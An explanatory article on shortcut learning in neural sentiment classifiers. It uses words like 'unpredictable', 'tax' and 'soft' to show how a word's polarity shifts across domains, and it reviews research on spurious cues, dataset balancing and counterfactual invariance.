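# Early-layer shortcuts in neural classifiers: why a single word can carry the wrong sentiment in a new domain

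## What is a shortcut, and what are the early layers of a text classifier?

A sentiment classifier is a program that predicts whether the writer of a text approves or disapproves of its subject. Turney's *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* gives the example of "unpredictable", which is praise when it describes a film's plot and a complaint when it describes a car's steering. A classifier trained only on film reviews may treat the word by itself as a sign of approval, which can work well for other film reviews but lead it to misjudge a review that complains about a car's unpredictable steering.

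Researchers call this kind of rule a shortcut. Its location in the network matters because most modern classifiers process text in stages, and the stages nearest the input handle each word mostly on its own.

### From a review to a verdict

Suppose we give the review "An unpredictable plot" to a classifier built on a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A standard example is BERT (Devlin et al., 2018).

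Software first splits the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some vocabularies would split "unpredictable" into several tokens, but this example assumes it stays whole. BERT also adds a classification token at the front, which doesn't represent a word and serves only to collect information for the prediction.

The model then looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. BERT adds another vector that encodes the token's position in the text. But the table entry for "unpredictable" is the same whether the next word is "plot" or "steering", so the word's vector does not yet distinguish praise from complaint.

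The input then passes through a series of layers, twelve in the common version of BERT. Each layer is one round of processing and consists of several attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which is only part of a layer in the larger sense.

An attention head moves information between positions. From the current vector at each position it computes a query, a key and a value, all by multiplying with matrices that the model learned in training. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $u$ depends on how well the query at $t$ matches the key at $u$:

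$$a_{t,u} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_j \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}$$

where $m$ is the length of the query vector. The head averages the values with these weights and adds the result, after one more matrix multiplication, to the vector at $t$. If "unpredictable" gives a large weight to "plot", its vector now holds a trace of "plot".

The MLP layer works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $h$ is the vector at that position and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and adds the output to $h$. It can combine information from other words only after the heads have brought it to that position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a head that brings "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", after which an MLP layer can form a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. In the same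 way, an MLP layer could combine "unpredictable" and "plot" into something like "surprising story".

Every component adds to the running vector and none replaces it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vectors after layer $\ell$ as a sum (leaving out a rescaling step):

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding. It remains a term in the sum at every layer, so any information it carries about a word's polarity (whether the word is positive or negative) can reach the final layer unless later components cancel it.

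After the last layer, the classifier takes the vector at the classification marker, multiplies it by a weight vector $w$ and adds a constant to get a score $s$. A fixed formula turns the score into the probability that the review is positive:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

So the score is the logarithm of the odds. A score of 2 means a probability of about 0.88, a score of −2 means about 0.12, and a score of 0 means 0.5.

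According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the output layer receives only the marker's final vector, which leaves out useful information at other positions. "Unpredictable" can therefore affect the classification only if an attention head copies information from its position to the marker's, either directly or through another token. A head in the first layer copies little more than the word itself, but in later layers the word's vector may also include information from "plot" or "steering".

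### Where the weights come from

Developers train these matrices in two stages. They first pretrain the model on a large body of unlabelled text; BERT's main pretraining task is to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a particular task. For sentiment, they add the output layer and adjust the weights on labelled reviews to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$ for a positive review and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a negative one.

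Devlin and colleagues fine-tune all the pretrained weights. *On the rate of convergence of a classifier* (2021) notes that it is also possible to update only the small task-specific part. This choice determines which layers can learn a new shortcut. If the pretrained layers are frozen, the early layers process "unpredictable" exactly as they did before training on film reviews, and only the output layer can learn to count it as praise. With full fine-tuning, any layer can learn this, including the embedding table.

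In either case, the loss depends only on the label and the probability, so a classifier that reaches $p = 0.95$ by weighing the whole sentence has the same loss as one that reaches it from a single word.

### How early is early?

Only the embedding is entirely free of context, since the first attention heads can already mix in neighbouring words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated how much each input token contributes to each vector inside BERT. They found that a token's contribution to the vector at its own position shrinks gradually from layer to layer. It usually remains the largest single contribution, but it can be well under half of the total because many small contributions from the surrounding words add up.

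Another way to judge how far the early layers extend is to find which entry in the embedding table lies closest to the running vector at each layer. Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) did this for a BERT classifier of film reviews in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*. In one hostile review, the vector for "ashamed" stayed closest to the table's entry for "ashamed" through the ninth of the twelve layers, and by the last layer its nearest neighbours had nothing to do with shame. By this measure the early layers seem to extend surprisingly far up, but the measure is lenient, because a vector can remain recognisable as "ashamed" after taking on a good deal from the rest of the sentence.

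Other criteria put the boundary elsewhere. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found that twelve language models join word pieces into whole words mostly in the first 6–30% of their layers, depending on how the model encodes position. In a twelve-layer model, the boundary would then fall somewhere between the first and fourth layers. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) divides a model's computation into four stages, starting with this joining of word pieces, but notes that the boundaries are fuzzy and the stages can overlap.

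An early layer is a layer near the input whose output for a token still depends mostly on that token. This definition doesn't specify layer numbers, so a claim about the early layers of one model may not hold for the same layer numbers in another.

### Shortcuts and core features

The usual definition of a shortcut, from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues' *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), is a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions. Unlike an overfitted rule, which fails even on new examples from the same source as the training data, a shortcut works on those examples but fails on data from elsewhere, while the intended solution works on both.

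Their toy example uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. A person would sort the pictures by shape, but sorting by location would also work, as would counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A simple network trained on these pictures learned to use location. When the shapes appeared in other corners, its accuracy fell to chance. The people who set the task expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right feature.

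*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines a spurious correlation as one in the data between the label and a feature that is not relevant to solving the task as intended. A shortcut arises only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation, so two models trained on the same dataset can differ in whether they have the shortcut.

They also distinguish two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, so a model meant to recognise birds can end up recognising backgrounds. Others come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. More careful collection can remove the signature, but it will not remove the link between "unpredictable" and praise in film reviews, because critics do like unpredictable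 plots.

A core feature is a property of the input that stays predictive of the label when the shortcut stops working. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes this exact by splitting the input into a core part $z_c$ and a spurious part $z_s$, with label $y$:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid z_c, z_s) \neq p_{\text{train}}(y \mid z_c), \qquad p_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid z_c, z_s) = p_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid z_c)$$

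In training, the spurious part adds information that the core part lacks. In deployment, when the model is in use, it adds none.

This definition fits the photographer's signature, which becomes noise in a new collection, but it fits "unpredictable" badly. In car reviews the word is still evidence about the verdict, only in the opposite direction. Such a polarity reversal is worse for a classifier than a cue that stops being informative, because any reliance on the word now lowers accuracy. The looser definition, a rule that works on the training distribution and fails when conditions change, covers both cases.

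The field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) observe that many writers use "spurious" and "shortcut" almost interchangeably, though "spurious" tends to refer to accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to features that a model learns easily.

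### Why the usual test misses it

Developers normally shuffle their labelled texts, train on one part and test on the rest. Training and test texts are then independent draws from the same distribution ("i.i.d." in the literature), so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test.

The limit is easy to state. Let $r_1$ be the intended rule and $r_2$ the shortcut. Their accuracies can differ only through texts on which they give different answers, so

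$$|\text{accuracy}(r_1) - \text{accuracy}(r_2)| \le \Pr(r_1(x) \neq r_2(x))$$

If the two rules disagree on 2 film reviews in 100, their accuracies on film reviews differ by at most two percentage points. Testing them on a million film reviews would measure that gap more precisely but wouldn't widen it.

Anti-correlated examples, in which the shortcut points to the wrong label, could distinguish a classifier that relies on the shortcut from one that doesn't. In film reviews, where "unpredictable" is usually praise, "an unpredictable mess" is one such example. A film test set may contain a few, but averaging over thousands of ordinary reviews hides their effect on the score. If it contains none, no scoring method can reveal the difference. A tester would have to write some or use a source where "unpredictable" is usually a criticism.

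### Domains and kinds of shift

Such a source is a different domain. A domain is a source of text with its own topics and usage, such as film reviews, car reviews or company filings. In mathematical terms it has its own joint distribution $p(x,y)$ over texts $x$ and labels $y$, and a distribution shift is any difference between the distribution in training and the one in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts shifts into three main kinds. They follow from the two ways to factor the joint distribution, $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ and $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, with $q$ for whichever factor has changed:

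| Kind | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: the inputs change | $p(x)\,p(y \mid x) \to q(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ | More reviews of horror films, fewer of comedies |
| Label shift: the class proportions change | $p(y)\,p(x \mid y) \to q(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ | A bad year, with more negative reviews of the usual sort |
| Concept shift: the relation between input and label changes | $p(x)\,p(y \mid x) \to p(x)\,q(y \mid x)$ | The same wording now signals the opposite verdict |

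Concept shift does the most damage because it changes $p(y \mid x)$, which is what a classifier estimates. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, describes the extreme case, in which the new probability of a positive label is one minus the old. Any improvement on one task then makes the model worse on the other. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) argues that no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind without information about the change, such as new labelled examples.

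A move from film reviews to car reviews usually involves all three kinds of shift at once. Which kind affects "unpredictable" depends on what one counts as the input. If $x$ is the full text, this is covariate shift, because "the steering is unpredictable" is a complaint in either domain but film reviewers rarely write it. If $x$ records only whether the word "unpredictable" occurs, the relation between $x$ and $y$ reverses, which is concept shift. Ignoring the neighbouring words therefore turns a manageable problem into one that no fixed rule can solve. This is unavoidable when a review consists only of the word "Unpredictable", since there are no neighbouring words to use.

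### Reading a layer with a linear probe

To find out what a given layer has to offer, researchers often fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal vectors as its input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. For the vector $h_k$ at layer $k$, the probe computes

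$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

where softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$; the network itself stays as it was.

The probe's accuracy measures how easily a linear rule can extract a property from a layer, not how much information about the property the layer contains. Later layers are computed from earlier ones, so they can make information about the input easier for a simple classifier to use, but they cannot add any. A weak result at an early layer therefore does not prove that the property is absent.

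A probe can also score well partly by memorising its training data. One remedy, reviewed in Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is to train a second probe on randomised labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. The larger problem is that a probe shows what a layer encodes, not what the model uses. Barez and colleagues point out that a layer can hold leftover information that no later component uses. This mistake is especially easy to make with "unpredictable", which tends to accompany positive labels in film reviews. A probe on the word's bare embedding could therefore predict the verdict better than chance even if the classifier gave the word no weight. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to remove or swap it inside the network and check whether the verdict changes.

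## How can the same word praise in one domain and condemn in another?

Turney and Littman point out in *Measuring Praise and Criticism* that "unpredictable" means much the same in "unpredictable plot" as in "unpredictable steering": you can't tell what will happen next. The word praises a plot but criticizes steering because people like surprises in a story and dislike them in a car. A program therefore can't tell whether the word is praise or criticism by picking the right sense, as it might for an ambiguous word like "bank".

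Some words are much more sensitive to context than others. Turney and Littman scored words by how strongly they were associated with seven positive words, such as "good" and "superior", and seven negative ones, such as "bad" and "inferior". When they replaced these fourteen with words of similar frequency that a standard dictionary also marks as positive or negative, the scores became much less accurate. The replacements included "raise" and "capital", which are negative in "raise a protest" and "capital offense" but not in most other phrases.

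Turney's earlier review classifier tried to get around the problem by scoring pairs of words, so that "unpredictable" always came with a neighbour. For each phrase, a search engine counted the web pages on which it appeared within ten words of "excellent" or of "poor":

$$\text{SO}(\text{phrase}) = \log_2 \frac{\text{hits}(\text{phrase near "excellent"}) \cdot \text{hits}(\text{"poor"})}{\text{hits}(\text{phrase near "poor"}) \cdot \text{hits}(\text{"excellent"})}$$

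A positive score means that the phrase appears near "excellent" more often than near "poor", after allowing for how common those two words are. The program classified a review as positive if the average score of its phrases was positive. It was right on 84% of car reviews but only 66% of film reviews.

Turney explains that gap by noting that good films often contain unpleasant things, so it isn't evidence of polarity reversal. One reviewer who gave *The Matrix* five stars loved how a character seemed "even more evil", and the phrase "more evil" scored −4.4. Turney also acknowledged that he hadn't shown the second word in each phrase to be necessary. His "unpredictable" example illustrates the problem well but doesn't show how common it is.

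### Company filings

Many finance researchers measured the tone of company reports by counting negative words from a Harvard dictionary developed for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, checked this dictionary against 50,115 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Words that are not usually negative in a financial text made up 73.8% of the negative word count. "Tax" alone accounted for 4.8% and "costs" for another 4.6%. "Vice" appeared often because companies have vice-presidents.

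The 73.8% is a share of occurrences, not of distinct words, so a few very common words have a large effect on it. 25 misclassified words accounted for almost half of the negative count. The figure also depends on Loughran and McDonald's judgement of which words are negative in finance.

Most of their examples become neutral rather than reversing. A company that mentions tax is neither boasting nor complaining. Such words only add noise if they are spread evenly across companies, but some cluster in particular industries. "Mine" made up more than a quarter of the negative words in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, and "cancer" was the tenth most common negative word among pharmaceutical companies. A program that relied on the dictionary would score these companies as negative because of the business they are in.

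Loughran and McDonald compiled their own list of 2,337 negative words, about half of which were also in the Harvard dictionary once it was expanded to include inflected forms. Companies that used more of the words on the new list tended to have lower stock returns in the days after filing, but the Harvard words showed no such pattern. When Loughran and McDonald gave less weight to very common words, the two lists produced similar results, which suggests that a few frequent neutral words on the Harvard list were mostly responsible for obscuring the pattern.

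Even a list made for finance may not suit every kind of financial text. In *The colour of finance words*, García, Hu and Rohrer (2022) derived new lists from how stock prices moved around 85,530 earnings calls, in which managers discuss quarterly results with analysts. Their procedure dropped most of Loughran and McDonald's words, including "against" from the negative list and "confident" from the positive one. Part of the disagreement may come from using prices instead of human judgement, but managers on a call also speak differently from lawyers drafting a filing. Loughran and McDonald's negative words also became less negative over the years in annual reports, according to *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*.

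Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, tested twelve methods on 2,264 sentences of financial news that experts had unanimously labelled positive, neutral or negative. VADER, a general word list, got 57% right, and Loughran and McDonald's finance-specific list got 64%. About 61% of the sentences were neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have beaten VADER and come close to Loughran and McDonald's list. Qwen 2.5, a small general-purpose language model that takes context into account, got 92% without any special training for the task.

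### Online communities and past centuries

Many words in the filings lose their polarity. The broadest survey of words that reverse it is *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, by Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016). They built a separate sentiment lexicon, a list of words with polarity scores, for each of the 250 largest communities on the discussion site Reddit. The comments were not labelled as positive or negative, so their method, SentProp, inferred polarity from how each community used its words.

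SentProp starts with ten words that should be positive in any community, such as "love" and "awesome", and ten that should be negative, such as "hate" and "awful". It gives every word a vector based on the words that tend to appear within four places of it, so words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. It then links each word to its nearest neighbours and simulates a random walk along the links, starting from the positive words and returning to them from time to time. A second walk does the same from the negative words. If $p^P(w)$ and $p^N(w)$ are the scores that word $w$ gets from the two walks, its polarity is

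$$\frac{p^P(w)}{p^P(w) + p^N(w)}$$

rescaled so that the average word in the community scores zero. If a community uses "soft" in the same surroundings as "weak", for example, the negative walk will tend to reach it more often and its score will fall. Hamilton and colleagues repeated the procedure 50 times with random subsets of the starting words to see how far the scores depended on that choice.

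"Soft" had positive sentiment in r/TwoXChromosomes, a community devoted to women's perspectives, and negative sentiment in r/sports. "Crazy" and "insane" were positive in r/sports and negative in r/TwoXChromosomes, perhaps because sports fans use them to describe spectacular plays.

The researchers compared whole vocabularies using Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation. Ignoring ties, $\tau$ is the share of pairs of shared words that two communities rank in the same order, from negative to positive, minus the share they rank in the opposite order. Among the quarter of shared words with the strongest sentiment, $\tau$ was 0.41 between r/TwoXChromosomes and r/sports, so the two communities agreed on the order of about 70% of pairs. Between r/TwoXChromosomes and r/TheRedPill, a men's community it is often in open conflict with, $\tau$ was 0.58, or agreement on about 79% of pairs. This is only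 one comparison, but people who argue with each other about the same things may use words more similarly than people who talk about different things. $\tau$ also falls when a word is merely stronger in one community than in the other, so a low $\tau$ doesn't necessarily mean that many words have reversed their sentiment.

Hamilton and colleagues then applied the method to 150 years of American English. More than 5% of sentiment-bearing words switched from positive to negative or the reverse. "Lean" once suggested weakness and now suggests fitness, while "pathetic" used to be closer in meaning to "passionate". When moves to and from neutral are included, more than 25% of all words changed their label. "Sorry", for example, moved from the negative sense in "a sorry state" to the milder one in "sorry about that".

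These percentages are rough. SentProp's scores for one recent decade of the same historical collection had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with human ratings, so some of the apparent switches are probably errors.

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon*, give a more direct reason for caution. They ran SentProp on reviews of fridges, blenders and washing machines and on tweets about films, then picked the 20 words in each domain whose polarity seemed to differ most from a general lexicon. Two people who knew the domain confirmed only 15 of the 80. Wang and colleagues' own method, which checks whether writers join two words with "and" or "but", got 54 of 80. SentProp was a rival method, and it was not designed for this task. Even so, the words at the top of a list of apparent reversals are the ones with the most extreme scores,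 and an extreme score is often a mistake.

Among the confirmed cases, "crush" is normally negative but is praise for a blender, and "cold" is praise for a fridge. Correcting the sentiment assigned to such words raised a word-list classifier's accuracy from 61% to 79%, but this was measured only on sentences containing words that the tested methods had flagged.

### What a wrong weight does to a verdict

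Wang and colleagues note that a classifier trained on labelled texts from its own domain doesn't need such corrections, because the labels already reflect how people use words there. Problems arise when the classifier is used in another domain, and an invented example shows how badly a single word can mislead it.

Suppose we have 500 positive and 500 negative film reviews, and the same numbers of car reviews. "Unpredictable" occurs in 40 of the positive film reviews and 10 of the negative ones. Among the car reviews, it occurs in 5 positive and 45 negative ones. Before we read a review, the odds that it is positive are even, so their logarithm is zero. The word's log-odds weight is the amount by which its presence moves that logarithm:

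$$w_{\text{film}} = \ln\frac{40/500}{10/500} = \ln 4 \approx +1.39, \qquad w_{\text{car}} = \ln\frac{5/500}{45/500} = \ln\frac{1}{9} \approx -2.20$$

A rule that treats "unpredictable" as praise is right on 40 of the 50 film reviews that contain the word, or 80%. It is right on only 5 of the 50 car reviews that contain the word, or 10%, which is worse than random guessing.

Real classifiers also use the rest of the text. Suppose the other words in a car review contribute −1.0 to the score, so that without "unpredictable" the probability of a positive verdict would be 27%. Adding the film weight gives a score of 0.39 and a probability of 60%, so the classifier calls the review positive. With the car weight the score is −3.20 and the probability is 4%. (Simply adding the two contributions assumes that the word and the rest of the review are independent pieces of evidence once we know the verdict,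 which is rarely quite true.)

A word can cause trouble in a new domain by reversing its sentiment. "Lightweight", for example, is positive for electronics and negative for films, according to *Learning Domain-Sensitive and Sentiment-Aware Word Embeddings* (2018). A word can also cause trouble by becoming neutral, like "tax" in company filings, or by being new to the classifier, which then has no weight for it. *Optimization Of Cross Domain Sentiment Analysis Using Sentiwordnet* (2014) notes that electronics reviews use "compact" and "blurry", while video game reviews use "hooked" and "boring".

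The same invented car review shows how these failures differ:

| What happens to the word | Weight the classifier uses | Correct weight | Probability it gives | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is new to the classifier | 0 | −2.20 | 27% | 4% |
| It becomes neutral | +1.39 | 0 | 60% | 27% |
| It reverses | +1.39 | −2.20 | 60% | 4% |

With a new word, the classifier misses some evidence but still gets this review right. With a word that has become neutral, it counts evidence that isn't there and pushes every review containing the word towards "positive", which makes it less accurate on negative reviews but can help on positive ones. With a reversed word, the push is usually in the wrong direction. The classifier then multiplies the odds by 4 when it should divide them by 9, so they end up too high by a factor of 36.

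Even so, overall accuracy might hardly change, because "unpredictable" appears in only 50 of the 1,000 car reviews. If the classifier labeled those 50 by that word alone, it would get 40 more of them wrong with the film rule than with the car rule, a loss of four percentage points over all the reviews. A classifier that relies on many such words could lose much more accuracy.

### The word changes sides, but the full text may not

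For the word alone, the reversal in this example is concept shift, but for the full text it may be only covariate shift. To see why, let $u$ stand for the presence of "unpredictable", $t$ for the thing it describes and $y = 1$ for a positive review. Then

$$p(y=1 \mid u) = \sum_t p(y=1 \mid u, t)\; p(t \mid u)$$

The first factor is the chance that a review is positive when it calls a particular thing unpredictable. The second is how often the word describes that thing. Suppose the first factor is 80% for stories and 10% for steering in both domains. If film reviewers use the word only for stories and car reviewers use it only for steering, then 80% of the film reviews containing it are positive and 10% of the car reviews are, as in the invented counts, although only the second factor differs between the domains.

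If "unpredictable" describes the story in half of its uses in driving-game reviews and the steering in the other half, a review containing the word has a 45% probability of being positive. This corresponds to a weight of −0.20 if positive and negative reviews are again equally common. The word therefore looks almost neutral, even though each use is strong evidence of the reviewer's opinion. A classifier that gives the word a single weight can't use that evidence, but one that also considers what the word describes could apply the same rule to all three kinds of review.

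A classifier would still have to learn that rule from its training data. Film reviews rarely mention steering, so a classifier trained on them learns almost nothing about it. A stable relation between full texts and labels lets one classifier work in both domains, but training on only one of them may not be enough.

The same text can also call for a different label when the language changes. In the 1850s "a terrific storm" would have been a terrifying one, but someone could write the same words today in admiration. Reading the neighbouring words more carefully may not help, because the classifier would need to know when the author was writing. Something similar can happen between communities if the meaning of a short comment such as "he's soft" depends on what everyone there takes for granted.

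### Reversal within one domain

If a word's sentiment depends on the thing it describes, the word should be able to reverse within a single domain, and many do. In camera reviews, "long" is praise when it describes battery life but a complaint when it describes start-up time. Zhao, Qin and Liu (2012), in *Collocation Polarity Disambiguation Using Web-based Pseudo Contexts*, collected 4,861 pairs of an opinion word and the thing it describes from Chinese reviews of cameras, cars, notebooks and phones. In more than 20% of the pairs, the opinion word's polarity depends on what it describes.

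The Korean word "khuta" ("big") is praise for a phone's screen or buttons, but *Semantic Polarity of Adjectival Predicates in Online Reviews* (2012) reports that its polarity can change with the feature and, even for the same feature, with the kind of product. Loughran and McDonald note that in company filings, "increase" means something different before "revenues" than before "costs".

A domain often roughly indicates what a word is describing. Film reviewers mostly apply "unpredictable" to stories, so knowing that a text is a film review helps determine the word's sentiment. But a camera reviewer may use "long" both to praise the battery life and to criticize the start-up time. A separate word list for each domain would therefore handle "unpredictable" but not "long".

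Looking at pairs of words can resolve some cases where a single word's sentiment is ambiguous. García and colleagues' lists distinguish "solid demand" from "soft demand" and "best quarter" from "best estimate". But any particular pair is much rarer than the words in it. Zhao and colleagues found 1,001 pairs with context-dependent opinion words, and 600 of them occurred only once in all the reviews. A classifier that learned a separate weight for each pair would have only one example of each of those 600, but many examples of a word like "long".

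## Is a domain-dependent word a spurious cue or a real one?

A word can predict a reviewer's verdict without describing quality. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, give the example of "Spielberg", which their film review classifier treated as a sign of a good review because many of Steven Spielberg's films get good reviews. The same classifier gave "Seagal", the surname of the action film actor Steven Seagal, more weight as a sign of a bad review than "failure". Unlike these names, "unpredictable" does express an opinion once we know what it describes.

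Wang and Culotta call a word genuine if replacing it would tend to change the label. To estimate this, they looked for sentences that used a different word in a similar context. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive sentence and "it's rare to see a movie that" from a negative one, which suggests that "refreshing" is genuine. "Under the direction of Spielberg" and "under the direction of Kevin" both came from positive sentences, which suggests that "Spielberg" is spurious.

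### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, set a much stricter standard. They argue that in a language understanding task, no single word should predict the label by itself. If there are two labels and $x_i = 1$ means that word $i$ is present, the condition is

$$p(y=1 \mid x_i=1) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every word } i$$

This applies even to "amazing", because a writer can negate it or use it sarcastically, and a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that a developer who only wants to classify film reviews accurately should use the word as a cue. Their condition is meant for researchers who want to test whether a machine understands how people express sentiment.

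Real datasets break the condition, and Gardner and colleagues describe how with a simple model. Imagine that someone collects texts from a source that meets it. Whenever a text contains the word and is negative, the collector rejects it with probability $r$ and draws another. For every positive text containing the word that stays in, only $1-r$ negative ones do on average, so

$$p(y=1 \mid x_i=1) = \frac{1}{1+(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

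In the invented film reviews, 40 of the 50 that contain "unpredictable" are positive, which corresponds to $r = 0.75$. The model describes only the resulting data, so it applies even if nobody threw reviews away. It also shows why collecting more reviews from the same source doesn't help, because about 80% of those containing the word will still be positive.

To test whether a word breaks the condition, Gardner and colleagues compare its observed share of one label, $\hat{p}$, with the expected share, $p_0$, over $n$ occurrences:

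$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}} = \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/50}} \approx 4.2$$

If we tested only "unpredictable", any $z$ above about 2.3 would be significant at the 1% level. But when we test thousands of words, some will look unbalanced by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Correcting for that many tests raised their threshold to about 5. A count of 40 out of 50 falls short of that, but 80 out of 100 would pass ($z = 6$). A word that occurs 10,000 times would reach the threshold if only 52.5% of the texts containing it were positive, so a word with a high $z$ can still be a weak predictor.

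Even with this correction, a very large number of SNLI words failed the test. Gardner and colleagues also gave a classifier trained on SNLI single words as its whole input. On average, the classifier assigned a label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the classifier treats the same words in a sentence.

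If "Spielberg" also occurred in 40 positive film reviews and 10 negative ones, it would get the same $z$ as "unpredictable", so the test can't distinguish between them. Gardner and colleagues don't think it should, because they count every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious.

### What balancing every word would cost

One response to this argument is to balance the training data until no word predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that this would remove both too little and too much. Their example is a training set of four texts:

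| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced. But a classifier could still memorise the four pairs, and it would then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". We could prevent this by also balancing pairs of words, so that "very good" was negative half the time, but then there would be nothing to learn from these four texts. More generally, if we balance every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, no information about the label remains. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate degree of balancing would be useful.

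They also doubt that we should look for one. People often leave out context, so a reader needs a default interpretation. If a film review consists only of the word "Unpredictable", the best guess is that the writer liked the film, and a classifier trained on balanced data couldn't make that guess. The default would be wrong for a car, but having no default would make the classifier worse on films without making it better on cars.

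Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather train models on texts with more varied contexts, such as negation and sarcasm, and let them decline to answer when the context is insufficient. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant. The classifier called it positive with 99.99% confidence. This is one example from a 2022 paper, but it shows the problem with forcing a classifier to choose between two labels.

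### A word can matter without predicting anything

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes whether a word predicts the label in the data from whether replacing the word would change the label. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive label if reviewers like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" can reverse it, so Eisenstein calls the label invariant to "pizza" but not to "amazing".

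He shows that neither property implies the other. "Pizza" is informative even though the label is invariant to it. Pooling the invented film and car reviews gives the opposite case. "Unpredictable" then appears in 45 positive reviews and 55 negative ones, so $z = -1$ and the word passes Gardner and colleagues' test, but it still matters in every review. A rule based only on the word gets at most 55 of the 100 right, while a rule that also uses whether the review is about a film or a car gets 85.

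Eisenstein concludes that a word must predict the label to be a spurious cue, but that this isn't enough. Someone who knows the task must also judge which replacements should leave the label unchanged, and no statistic computed from the texts and labels can substitute for that judgement.

Eisenstein also expects the two kinds of correlation to differ in stability. The link between "pizza" and praise can reverse if we collect reviews from people who dislike pizza, while the link between "amazing" and praise should break only if the word changes its meaning. "Unpredictable" doesn't fit this pattern, because its sentiment reverses between films and cars while its meaning stays the same. In Eisenstein's simplified model, sentiment depends on the verb and the adjective but never on the subject. But replacing "plot" with "steering" in "the plot was unpredictable" reverses the label, so here the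 label depends on the noun too.

### Which changes should leave the verdict alone?

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn invariance into a requirement on the classifier. Let $Z$ be something that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as the director's name, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if $Z$ had the value $z$. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

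$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

We can't check this directly in an ordinary dataset, because it doesn't contain the same review rewritten for another director. Veitch and colleagues therefore work out what an invariant classifier's predictions should look like in the data we do have. The answer depends on whether the label causes the text or the reverse.

A reviewer forms an opinion of a film before writing the review, and that opinion shapes the text. Among reviews with the same label, a sentiment classifier's scores should therefore not depend on the director. Suppose 80% of reviews that mention Spielberg are positive, compared with 50% of the others. A perfect classifier would reproduce that difference, so requiring equal scores for the two groups overall would force it to make mistakes. When predicting how many readers will vote a review helpful, however, the text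 comes before the votes. If sentiment and helpfulness are linked only by a common cause, such as the type of product, an invariant classifier's scores should be the same overall for positive and negative reviews.

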